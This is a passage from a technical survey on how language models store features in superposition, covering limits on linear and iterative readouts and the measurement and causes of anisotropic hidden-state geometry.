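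For a real equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1, the test gives a limit of about 1/(2μ), which is of order √d when n is several times d. The limit would be 26 at the size of the running example, the same as in the coherence theorem. For Gaussian matrices with n ≥ d ≥ 100, the guarantee is of order √(d/log n), with probability at least 90%. Its constants are so loose that they only place the limit between 2 and 161 in the running example.

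Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider other linear readouts by letting the probe v_i for a feature differ from its direction w_i. They require every reading to be within ε of the true coefficient, for every input with at most k active features and coefficients between −1 and 1. If v_i = w_i, keeping kμ below ε is enough, and random directions achieve this when d is of order k² log n. With the constants in their proof, and the same tolerance and failure chance as before, the running example allows k = 3, compared with 19 for a fixed support.

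Garg and colleagues then prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, because d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). They consider the n × n table of dot products between probes and directions, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries near 1. By a theorem of Alon, such a table must have high rank if its other entries are all small. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. They then use a counting argument to show that some probe responds to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating k such features together makes the error exceed the tolerance. A version of the limit also holds for binary features, even with an added constant and an activation function such as ReLU.

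But separate probes relax the requirement on angles between feature directions, because each probe, rather than each feature direction, must be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions have cosines close to 1 with each other and linear probes still work. For example, adding the same perpendicular vector to each of several nearly orthogonal vectors can give every pair a cosine of 0.5. This is the cone example of the first section, where a probe that leaves out the shared vector cuts the interference from 5 to about 0.07. However, this probe has to be √2 times as long as the feature directions, so it also amplifies noise. If all probes and directions have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, the feature directions must still be nearly orthogonal.

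Better probes also cannot lower the average interference by much. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if every probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature, the mean squared dot product between probes and other features is at least the square of the Welch bound. In the running example, this minimum is only 14% below 1/d, the mean square for random directions read with plain dot products.

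### What iterative decoding adds

For suitable dictionaries, basis pursuit recovers every support when d is of order k log(n/k). The quadratic dependence on k therefore comes from the one-step readout, not from storing the features as a sum.

Iterative methods do better because they can subtract the interference from features they have already identified. Suppose that, in the running example with random directions, 18 features are active at strength 1 and a nineteenth at strength 0.2. In a one-step readout, nearly 200 inactive features have readings above 0.2, so the weak feature cannot be distinguished from them. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the 18 strong features first, since their readings are much higher than the rest, and subtracts their contributions. The remainder is almost entirely the weak feature, and the largest reading of any inactive feature falls to about 0.02. Vompa notes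 that this method suits coefficients that fall off steeply from largest to smallest.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder applies a single linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot recover the exact coefficients of every sparse input when features outnumber dimensions, although it can succeed on most randomly sampled ones. A transformer could in principle run an iterative algorithm across its many layers, so Vompa argues that a language model might use features that a standard sparse autoencoder cannot read.

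| Readout | Supports covered | Sufficient dimension | k for 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Every support | order k² log n | 3 (Garg and colleagues) |
| One step | Any one fixed support, with 99% probability | order k log n | 19 (Vompa) |
| Iterative | Every support | order k log(n/k) | 4 (coherence theorem) |
| Iterative | Typical supports | order k log(n/k) | about 280 (estimate) |

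The 4 in the third row is low because it depends only on the largest cosine. The 280 assumes that recovery begins at d = 2k ln(n/k), so it is not a guarantee. The constant 2 fits the simulations by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

### Learned directions and co-occurring features

The figure of 19 assumes independent random directions and supports chosen without regard to them. Trained models satisfy neither condition exactly.

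Borobia and colleagues test the first. For each dictionary, they compute the smallest mean-square interference that any linear readout can achieve and divide it by the theoretical minimum above. Random dictionaries of matching shapes score between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 released weight matrices they examined, 24 of them sparse autoencoder decoders, score higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Autoencoders trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model score at most 1.0065, which suggests that most of the excess reflects what the model learned.

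For typical inputs, this is a fairly small departure. A variance 20% larger would lower Vompa's 19 to about 16. However, the score is an average over features and assumes the best linear readout for each dictionary, so a plain dot product could do considerably worse on some features. The departure is also larger in the worst case. As k increases, each released matrix eventually has a feature that no linear rule with a threshold can always read correctly, and this happens with 4 to 40 fewer active features than for a random dictionary of the same shape.

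Co-occurrence can have a much larger effect. Without independence, the variance of the interference is

Var(I_i) = Σ_{j≠i} Σ_{l≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩⟨w_i, w_l⟩ Cov(x_j, x_l)

which reduces to the earlier formula only when the covariances between different features are zero. Suppose that ten features each have cosine 0.1 with w_i. If they are active independently and rarely, they seldom add more than 0.1 or 0.2 to the reading of feature i. If they always appear together, they add 1.0 each time, enough for a false positive, and their contribution to the variance is ten times as large. Neither k nor any cosine has changed.

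This can also help if feature i is usually present when the other ten are. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this constructive interference. It works best when a few patterns of co-occurrence account for most of the variation in the features, which they find is often approximately true of real data, including text. In the older toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features instead tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that rarely occurred together tended to get opposite ones. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the older models' data, in which no small set of patterns dominated, so a purely linear compression would have merged correlated features into one.

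Constructive interference helps less with unusual combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July". If the directions for "Christmas" and "December" are similar, each strengthens the other's reading in most text. In this phrase "December" is absent, so it doesn't strengthen the reading for "Christmas" and may itself be misread as active. A trained model may therefore do better than the independent calculation on common text and worse on rare combinations, so k = 19 is neither an upper nor a lower limit for it.

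## Choosing a cosine statistic and a random baseline

The limits in the last two sections depend on different statistics of the cosines in W. The coherence theorem uses the largest cosine, while the interference on a typical input depends on the mean squared cosine. Most published measurements of language models instead report the mean cosine over random pairs. A set of vectors can look random by one of these statistics and far from random by another. The researcher therefore has to choose the statistic that suits the question, then work out its value for vectors without the structure of interest.

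### Mean, mean square and maximum

Take N vectors, divide each by its length to get unit vectors u_1, …, u_N, and let m be their average. Multiplying out the squared length of m gives

‖m‖² = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j u_i · u_j

so the mean cosine over all pairs is the squared length of the average vector. The sum includes N pairs that match a vector with itself. Over distinct pairs, the mean is (N‖m‖² − 1)/(N − 1), which differs noticeably only when N is small.

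For squared cosines, the second-moment matrix S = (1/N) Σ u_i u_iᵀ takes the place of m. It is a d × d table that holds the average product of every two coordinates. Multiplying out again gives

tr(S²) = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j (u_i · u_j)²

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of S add up to 1, and each one is the share of the total squared length that lies along one direction. As in the derivation of the Welch bound, the sum of their squares, tr(S²), is smallest when all d of them are equal, which here gives 1/d. If D eigenvalues equal 1/D and the rest are zero, tr(S²) is 1/D. Its inverse therefore serves as an effective number of dimensions, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call the participation ratio.

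One pass through the vectors gives m and S, and the two identities then cover every pair exactly, without sampling. Finding the maximum, however, requires computing the cosine of every pair.

The mean cosine shows whether the vectors share a direction, the mean square shows how evenly they fill the space, and the maximum describes only the closest pair. Over distinct pairs, the absolute mean is never larger than the root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum absolute cosine. The other two must therefore be large when the absolute mean is large, but they can also be large when it is small. For example, if half the vectors point one way along a line and half point the other way, the mean cosine is about 0 and the mean square is 1. The mean square can also miss structure. Suppose we place many vectors on each of 2,304 perpendicular axes, with equal numbers pointing each way. The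 mean is then about 0 and the mean square about 1/2,304, as for random directions, but the maximum is 1 because many vectors are identical.

Ehler and Galanis (2011), in *Frame theory in directional statistics*, found a physical example of this in photographs of small rods in a container. The rods lay in three nearly equally spaced directions, and the standard test based on the mean square could not distinguish them from randomly oriented rods.

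*Detecting non-uniform patterns on high-dimensional hyperspheres* (Jiang and Pham, 2025) reviews all three statistics as tests of whether points are spread uniformly over a sphere. The mean gives an optimal test for clustering around one direction, but it cannot detect clustering around both ends of an axis. The mean square is optimal for clustering around both ends of an axis and weaker for clustering around one direction. Simulations suggest that the maximum is often a poor test of uniformity, but a coherence guarantee requires it.

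### What a mean cosine of 0.885 implies

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) estimated a mean cosine of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 768 dimensions. The mean squared cosine is at least the square of the mean, 0.885² ≈ 0.783, so the effective number of dimensions is at most 1/0.783 ≈ 1.28. This limit depends only on the mean cosine, so it would be the same in a model ten times as wide with the same mean cosine.

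The vectors may still carry information in many dimensions. If each unit vector is √0.885 times a shared direction plus √0.115 times a random direction perpendicular to it, the effective number of dimensions is 1.28, but it rises to 767 once we subtract the shared part. If the remainders instead all lie on a single line, half pointing each way, the effective number is 1.26 before the subtraction and 1 after it. The raw figure is nearly the same in both cases because it mostly repeats the mean cosine.

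Whether to subtract the mean depends on the family of vectors. For hidden states, both raw and centred cosines are useful, because the raw cosines describe the cone and the centred ones describe the variation around it.

Centring the output matrix makes sense because adding the same vector to every row adds the same amount to every token's score, which changes the raw cosines but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) found that the raw geometry of one model's output matrix correlated negatively with that of every other model. Subtracting the vocabulary mean raised the agreement between model families from 0.50 to 0.89.

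Decoder directions should not be centred. The interference formula contains the uncentred dot product w_i · w_j, so centring would hide overlap that affects a dot-product readout.

### Other measures of isotropy

Isotropy is the opposite of anisotropy, an even spread over directions. Most of the other measures in use are relatives of the statistics above.

The simplest measure is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors. When all lengths are equal, this ratio is the square root of the mean cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both as complementary measures, but for CodeLlama they are nearly redundant. The lowest ratio in any layer is 0.85, whose square is 0.72, and the lowest mean cosine is 0.74.

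Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, use the unnormalized length of the mean vector. In some models they find no significant correlation across layers between this length and the mean cosine, and they conclude that a common drift does not explain the anisotropy there. But the mean cosine is always the squared length of the average of the normalized vectors, so the lack of correlation must come mainly from differences in length between vectors or between layers.

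The partition-function ratio comes from research on word vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, define Z(c) = Σ exp(c · v), summed over all word vectors v, and divide the smallest value of Z over all unit vectors c by the largest. A ratio of 1 means that no direction stands out. An offset lowers the ratio, because the first-order term of Z is the dot product of c with the sum of all the vectors. The ratio also depends on scale. Dividing every vector by 1,000 changes no angles, but it moves every exponential, and therefore the ratio, close to 1. Mu and Viswanath report 0.7 for the word2vec vectors and 0.065 for GloVe, but the GloVe vectors are about four times as long, so these figures are not a comparison of angles alone.

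Nobody can search all unit vectors, so researchers evaluate Z only at the eigenvectors of the data. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, but Z(c) and Z(−c) differ. This may be why *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) found that rotating a set of points changed the estimate from 0.45 to 0.67. The ratio is still used, for example in *SemPA* (2026), a paper on sentence vectors.

Rudman and colleagues propose IsoScore as a replacement. Its seven steps reduce to (D − 1)/(d − 1). Here D = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the effective number of dimensions of the centred vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The score is 0 for points on a line and 1 for an even spread, and shifting or uniformly rescaling the vectors doesn't change it. However, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes IsoScore as a divergence from the uniform distribution, which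 is 0 rather than 1 for an even spread, so the name alone doesn't reliably identify the formula.

IsoScore keeps the vectors' original lengths, so a few very long vectors can determine the result. A theorem in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) implies that if one vector in a set of 1,000 is 1,000 times as long as the others, a single direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length. That vector would affect only 0.2% of the pairwise cosines.

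Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that it gives more weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues than the participation ratio does. In the example with random remainders, the uncentred effective rank is 3.1 for d = 768 and 3.5 for d = 2,304, while the participation ratio is 1.28 for both.

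Small samples bias all the measures that rely on a covariance matrix. Chun and colleagues show that, when every coordinate is available,

1/(measured dimensions) ≈ 1/N + 1/(true dimensions)

The 1/N term comes from pairing each vector with itself. Because of it, a sample of 1,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions appears to fill only about 700. Averaging over distinct pairs removes this bias for uncentred cosines, but centred data need the longer correction that Chun and colleagues derive.

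Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the same problem in IsoScore. They drew samples from a 768-dimensional distribution whose true score was 0.86, and small samples scored far lower. By the formula above, a sample of 700 points should score about 0.44. As a remedy, they blend the sample's covariance matrix with one from a much larger sample.

| Measure | Depends on a shared offset | Depends on overall scale | Sensitive to a few very long vectors | Biased in small samples |
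|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, distinct pairs | yes | no | no | no |
| Mean squared cosine, distinct pairs | yes | no | no | no |
| Largest cosine | yes | no | no | yes, it grows with N |
| Mean-vector length over mean length | yes | no | yes | slightly |
| Partition-function ratio | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| IsoScore | no | no | yes | yes |
| Effective rank, centred | no | no | yes | yes |

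Rudman and colleagues argue that the mean cosine does not measure isotropy, since it depends on the offset. They are right under their definition of isotropy, which concerns only the covariance matrix. But the mean cosine is a good measure of the shared direction, which is what the narrow cone refers to. Rudman and Eickhoff go too far when they write that the mean cosine is zero for any centred data. For example, nine copies of the number 1 and a single −9 have mean zero, but nine of their directions are +1 and one is −1. The mean direction is therefore 0.8, and the mean cosine is 0.8² = 0.64.

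### Baselines

Random directions are the simplest baseline. For N = 16,384 random directions in d = 2,304 dimensions, the mean cosine over distinct pairs has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation across random sets of √(2/d)/N, or about 0.000002. The mean squared cosine is 1/d ≈ 0.00043 and varies by only about 0.01% between sets. The maximum cosine varies more, falling between 0.115 and 0.136 in 98% of sets by the limit law of Cai and colleagues, which Jiang and Pham restate.

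Random directions give such consistent results that nearly every trained matrix will differ significantly from them, so a significance test is not much help. For example, a mean cosine of 0.001 would be more than 500 standard deviations from zero, but adding 0.001 to every cosine would raise the variance of the interference by only about 0.2%. It makes more sense to convert the difference into interference, or into a number of active features, and judge its size that way.

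Random directions account for N and d, while an untrained copy of the model also accounts for the architecture and the input text. Godey and colleagues passed vectors through an untrained transformer block, and the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs, whatever offset they had added to the inputs. Part of a cone may therefore exist before training. The two baselines agree for some other quantities. *Flag Varieties* (2026) measured the overlap between the subspaces that different attention heads use, and found 0.083 for both a randomly initialised GPT-2 and random subspaces.

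Another option is to shuffle the numbers in a trained model's vectors, but the result depends on the method. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reorders the coordinates separately for each experimental condition, which breaks any direction that the conditions share. If we instead shuffle each coordinate's values across the vectors, every coordinate keeps its mean and variance, so the mean vector is unchanged and most of the cone remains. This second shuffle would be useless as a baseline for a cone, but comparing the original vectors with the shuffled ones can show whether coordinates vary together.

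A stricter baseline uses random vectors with the same mean and covariance matrix as the measured ones, rescaled to unit length. The mean and mean square of their cosines will nearly match the measured values by construction, so this baseline can only test other statistics, above all the largest cosines. Suppose that 16,384 decoder directions have an effective number of dimensions of 1,000 and a largest cosine of 0.17. That is well above the range for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. But random vectors spread evenly over only 1,000 dimensions have a largest cosine of about 0.18, so the decoder directions' uneven spread over the 2,304 dimensions would explain the 0.17 without any unusually close pairs.

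The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports an overlap of 0.698 between the main directions of different model families. This looks very large against a baseline that shuffles the words, which gives 0.025. But a baseline that randomises the directions while keeping how far each word's vector moves gives 0.636, which leaves only about 9% of the overlap unexplained.

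The baseline for judging whether two particular hidden states are similar should be random pairs from the same layer. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have a mean cosine of 0.95. If random words in that layer average 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of unrelated words, even though 0.95 is high in absolute terms.

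### Sampling errors

The first token of a text is a common source of error. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, beyond a certain layer, the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction whatever the text. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel measured a mean cosine above 0.99 between first tokens and 0.623 between tokens in other positions. With texts of 128 tokens, only about one random pair in 16,000 consists of two first tokens, so these pairs barely change the mean. But they bring the maximum close to 1 and add a separate peak there to a histogram of the cosines. The usual remedy is to exclude the first position and report the exclusion.

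Later positions can also differ from one another, and tokens from one text resemble each other because they share a context. To see both effects, one can compute the mean cosine separately for pairs from the same position, the same text and different texts. In a short text, including self-pairs also raises the mean noticeably, because each has a cosine of 1. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) includes them, so a text of 20 perpendicular token vectors would score 0.05 instead of 0.

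An average cosine depends on whether tokens are weighted by frequency. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita et al., 2024) notes that "the" makes up about 6% of English text, while "isotropy" is more than a million times rarer. Hidden states sampled from running text reflect these frequencies automatically, but an average over the rows of a token matrix counts each word once. In the paper's tests on word vectors, the unweighted mean cosine had almost no correlation (0.04) with performance on a sentence-similarity task, while a frequency-weighted measure of symmetry reached 0.83. Weighting by frequency makes an average describe the matrix's typical use instead of the matrix itself. Frequency also matters for decoder directions, because a feature that is often active contributes more interference than a rare one with the same cosine. If the weighted and unweighted results differ a lot, frequent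 and rare items occupy different regions.

Mean-pooling, which averages a sentence's hidden states into one vector, inflates the cosines between sentences. Suppose each token's vector is a shared vector plus an independent random part, and let ρ be the ratio of the random part's average squared length to the shared vector's squared length. The expected cosine between two tokens is 1/(1 + ρ). Averaging t tokens divides the random part's average squared length by t, so the expected cosine between two averages is 1/(1 + ρ/t). If the expected cosine between tokens is 0.5, it rises to 0.91 between ten-token sentences and 0.99 between hundred-token sentences.

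This is the equal-length case of a formula from *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026), which confirmed it on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. With the paper's settings, the expected cosine is 0.02 between two single vectors and 0.71 between two averages of a hundred vectors. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the inflation there will be smaller. A cosine that rises with sentence length is a symptom of this error. The code-model figures of Diera and colleagues also come from mean-pooled vectors, so they cannot be compared with cosines between single tokens.

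The number of pairs matters much less for the mean than for the maximum. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) samples 1,000 token pairs per layer. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the mean is at most 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, because numbers between −1 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 1. Rudman and colleagues attribute the gap between their mean cosines and earlier ones to samples of this size, but a gap much larger than 0.03 must have another cause, such as different text or preprocessing. However, pairs that share a token or a text are not independent, so repeating the measurement on separate sets of texts gives a safer error estimate.

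A random sample of pairs is very unlikely to include the pair with the largest cosine. With 16,384 directions, a sample of 1,000 pairs has about one chance in 134,000 of including it, and even a sample of 500,000, the size Timkey and van Schijndel used, would include it less than 0.4% of the time. Finding the maximum reliably requires computing the cosine of every pair. A vocabulary of 256,128 tokens has about 33 billion pairs, too many to store comfortably, but a program can process them in blocks and keep only a histogram and the largest cosines.

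## Measuring hidden states: how narrow the cone is

Most of the evidence for a narrow cone comes from hidden states. Their published mean cosines range from just below 0.1 to 0.9999. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but much of it depends on the text and on exactly where the researcher reads the vector.

A mean cosine is easier to picture as an angle. It equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so its square root is the average cosine between a vector and the shared direction. A mean cosine of 0.6 therefore puts a typical vector about 39 degrees from the shared direction, 0.885 puts it at 20 degrees, and 0.99 puts it at 6 degrees. Only the 6-degree cone would look narrow in a drawing, but all three are narrow for 768 dimensions, where almost all random vectors are close to 90 degrees from any fixed direction.

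### The first layer-by-layer measurements

Ethayarajh made the first systematic measurement in 2019, using ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. ELMo uses recurrent networks, while the other two are transformers. BERT uses context from both sides of each word, while GPT-2 uses only the preceding context. The text came from sentence-similarity tests, in which the same words recur in different sentences. For each layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences and averaged the cosine similarities between their hidden states.

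In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher averages in their upper layers, though BERT's peaked before its final layer. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores context, had an average near zero.

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector depends on its context by taking the mean cosine between the word's vectors in different sentences and subtracting the layer's average cosine as a baseline. By this measure, the vectors in GPT-2's last layer were almost completely context-specific.

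The subtraction removes the cone's contribution to the cosine but doesn't correct for its effect on scale. Suppose each unit vector is √a times a shared direction plus √(1 − a) times an individual direction perpendicular to it. The cosine between two such vectors is a + (1 − a)c, where c is the cosine between their individual directions. Subtracting a leaves (1 − a)c, which is at most 1 − a. With a = 0.99, a word whose individual directions have a cosine of 0.5 across contexts gets an adjusted score of only 0.005. GPT-2's last layer would therefore have looked almost completely context-specific however similar a word's individual directions were across contexts. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − a recovers the 0.5.

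Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, repeated the measurement on four transformers of equal depth and width. GPT-2 and XLNet had much higher mean cosines than BERT and ELECTRA. They attribute this to whether a model learns from context in one direction or both. But two models per group is little evidence, and the four also differ in their training tasks.

Their analysis of variance is more informative. The ten leading directions accounted for 17 to 24% of the variance in BERT and up to 97% in GPT-2, where a single direction accounted for most of the variance in layers 3 to 8. ELECTRA's vectors were highly concentrated but had a low mean cosine because they formed dense groups far apart from one another.

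### Clusters inside the cone

ELECTRA is an extreme case of a wider pattern. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai and colleagues, 2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces among the hidden states of models such as BERT, and argued that the space is isotropic when viewed in the right way. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues) describes this result as local isotropy and says it suggests that transformers can already use the full capacity of their space without any correction for the cone.

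One can test for local isotropy by sorting the vectors into clusters, subtracting each cluster's mean and measuring again. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) did this and found that BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) were almost isotropic within clusters. GPT-2 was still far from isotropic, which contradicts the result of Cai and colleagues. The paper suggests that the choice of measure may explain the disagreement, because Cai and colleagues relied on cosine similarity.

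That explanation is plausible, because subtracting the mean usually brings the mean cosine close to zero, however unevenly the remaining variation is spread. A mean cosine near zero within clusters therefore shows that the shared offset is gone, but not that the vectors fill many dimensions, and the variance figures for GPT-2 suggest that they may not.

Clusters also make some unevenness unavoidable. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) shows that embeddings can be strictly isotropic, as measured by IsoScore, only if they have no clusters, which conflicts with linear classification. A linear classifier works best when the classes have well-separated centres, and separating the centres adds variance along the lines between them. IsoScore ignores any offset shared by all the embeddings, so this argument explains why hidden states should spread unevenly around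 their mean, but not why the mean is so far from zero.

### Whether self-attention causes the cone

Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to putting words in context, or at least a by-product of it. A rival explanation is that the training loss causes it by repeatedly pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a common direction.

Godey and colleagues tested the rival explanation on models where it should apply weakly or not at all. They examined four kinds of transformer that build representations from characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their input vocabulary. All four had a pronounced cone in at least one layer, and the cones seemed strongest in the models that also predicted characters or bytes. Three families of speech model had mean cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Several image transformers also had cones, but the mean cosine was low throughout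 ViT, and MiT appeared to be isotropic. Most of the convolutional image networks, which mainly combine neighbouring patches of an image, were isotropic too.

Rare words therefore can't be the whole explanation. Godey and colleagues propose that the cone comes from self-attention itself. Each token has a query vector and a key vector. The model takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and a softmax turns these dot products into weights that sum to 1. Attention is sharp when most of the weight falls on a few tokens.

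Two observations support the proposal. In an untrained transformer block, adding a large enough shared vector to all the inputs made attention sharper. Across checkpoints of a BERT model saved during training, the average query and the average key drifted along a common line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. Meanwhile, the dot products grew in magnitude and attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that drift is a way to achieve it.

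However, alignment between the average query and the average key cannot sharpen attention on its own. Each key is the average key plus an individual part. For any given query, the average key adds the same amount to every score, and adding a constant to all the inputs of a softmax doesn't change its output. Drift can still sharpen attention, because the dot products of a large average query with the individual parts of the keys shift every token's attention toward the same few keys. But the alignment of the two averages is poor evidence that this happens. The checkpoints also don't show whether sharp attention causes the drift or the reverse.

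Machina and Mercer (2024) provide the most direct evidence against the proposal. In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, they found nearly isotropic hidden states in some of the larger models in the Pythia family of language models. These models use self-attention, so self-attention does not make a cone inevitable. The MiT result of Godey and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

A weaker version of the proposal could still be true, in which self-attention pushes hidden states towards a cone and other parts of the model can cancel the push. Godey and colleagues raise the possibility of a similar cancellation in convolutional networks, some of which use a normalisation step that subtracts the mean. This weaker claim is consistent with the isotropic Pythia models, and the untrained block, whose outputs were slightly more alike than its inputs, gives it some support.

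Even so, self-attention can't be the only cause, since ELMo has no self-attention and Ethayarajh found cones in its upper layers. Mamba, a more recent recurrent design that updates a fixed-size state after each token, is a more extreme example. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) took the final state of Mamba-130M (130 million parameters) after each of a set of sentences. Over 1,000 pairs of these states, the mean cosine was 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.000044, so a typical state was about 0.6 degrees from the shared direction. Wagh and Singh suspect that the weights that write to the state push every sentence the same way, but they did not test this.

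Wagh and Singh also trained small classifiers on these states. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the classifier put all 1,043 sentences in the same class, and they conclude that its input was effectively constant. Their own sentiment results contradict this. A classifier trained on the same kind of state was right 79.0% of the time in a single run, compared with 84.4% for the average of Mamba's token outputs. About half the sentences in the sentiment test are positive, so a constant input would give about 50%. The small differences between the states evidently carry information that a classifier can use, even though the states lie in a cone less than a degree wide.

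### An explanation from training dynamics

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examines how weights change during training. Each term in a linear layer's gradient is the product of an error signal and an input to the layer, so the weights change mostly along directions in which the inputs vary. Bernas and colleagues assume that inputs near a given point lie close to a curved surface. Moving a short distance t from that point along the surface leads only about t² away from the tangent plane, so updates along the surface are about 1/t times as large as those perpendicular to it.

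They argue that this difference reinforces itself because early updates strengthen a few directions, later hidden states depend more on those directions, and the next updates follow them even more closely. Frequent tokens should add to the effect if their vectors stay near a fixed point. They do in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, where the correlation between a token's log frequency and how far its vector strays during training is about −0.5. The correlations are weaker in the two EuroBERT models, at about −0.2 and 0.1.

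Bernas and colleagues tested the idea on ten models with public training checkpoints. For each layer, they found the leading directions of variation in the early hidden states and compared the gradient along them with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the squared gradient per direction was often at least ten times as large along the leading directions as along the perpendicular ones. This ratio usually fell later in training. In EuroBERT-610m, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6 in the last layer but rose from 69 to 256 at the output of the first layer.

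Some of this excess is built into the test, because the inputs are a factor in the gradient and the test selects the directions in which those inputs vary most. In a second, less circular comparison, removing the leading directions from the gradients usually made them more isotropic than removing the perpendicular ones did.

The account from Bernas and colleagues doesn't fully explain the cone. They subtract a mean hidden state before analysing the gradients, which removes most of the shared offset, at least early in training. Their results may therefore explain why hidden states vary mainly along a few directions, but they do little to explain why the states share an offset. Bernas and colleagues also measure the isotropy of gradients with a variant of IsoScore, so their figures can't be compared with mean cosines of hidden states.

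### Wider spread and better prediction

If the cone wasted space that a model needs, models with narrower cones might predict text less well. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) reports a link of this kind between dispersion, which is 1 minus the mean cosine, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

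They cut text into 100,000 segments of 512 tokens and took the final-layer hidden state at the end of each. They grouped the segments by perplexity and computed the dispersion within each group. Groups with lower perplexity had more widely spread hidden states. This held for models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, including Gemma 2 2B, and for encyclopaedia articles, news and medical papers. In Llama-3.2-1B, there was no clear correlation in the early layers, but it grew stronger with depth.

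A simple mechanism could connect the two. The final normalisation gives hidden states roughly equal lengths, so when the part they share is longer, the part that differs between texts must be shorter. Unless the output vectors are longer to compensate, token scores then vary less from one context to another, and the model can't predict as confidently.

These results compare texts within one model, so they don't establish that a model with a wider cone predicts better than another model. Li and colleagues' figures for the GPT-2 family don't follow that pattern. The dispersion after the final block is 0.30 for DistilGPT2, the smallest model, 0.24 for GPT-2 small, 0.21 for medium and 0.68 for large.

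To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised spread. At the best learning rate, rewarding spread lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps from 83.0 to 82.0, while penalising it raised perplexity to 101.7. The reward helped more when the training data mixed encyclopaedia text with Python code and the term pushed apart only vectors from different sources, lowering perplexity on the encyclopaedia text from 166.9 to 155.2.

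So forcing hidden states together does harm, at least early in training, but spreading them further on a single kind of text helps only slightly. The runs were also very short, and Li and colleagues say they cannot settle the question of causality.

Ordinary training can widen the cone without any such term. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on encyclopaedia text increased the dispersion of its hidden states on that text. Astro-HEP-BERT, a BERT model for astrophysics and high-energy physics, was trained further on physics texts. According to *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024), its mean cosine fell by about 0.1 in the first pass through the data and by less in later passes. It ended just below 0.1, compared with slightly above 0.2 for the original BERT.

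Li and colleagues also checked whether the increase in spread came only from unrelated texts moving apart. They collected 500 groups of 100 passages, with every passage in a group followed by the same ten words. As Llama-3.2-1B trained further, distances grew both between groups and within them.

### How much the text and the readout point matter

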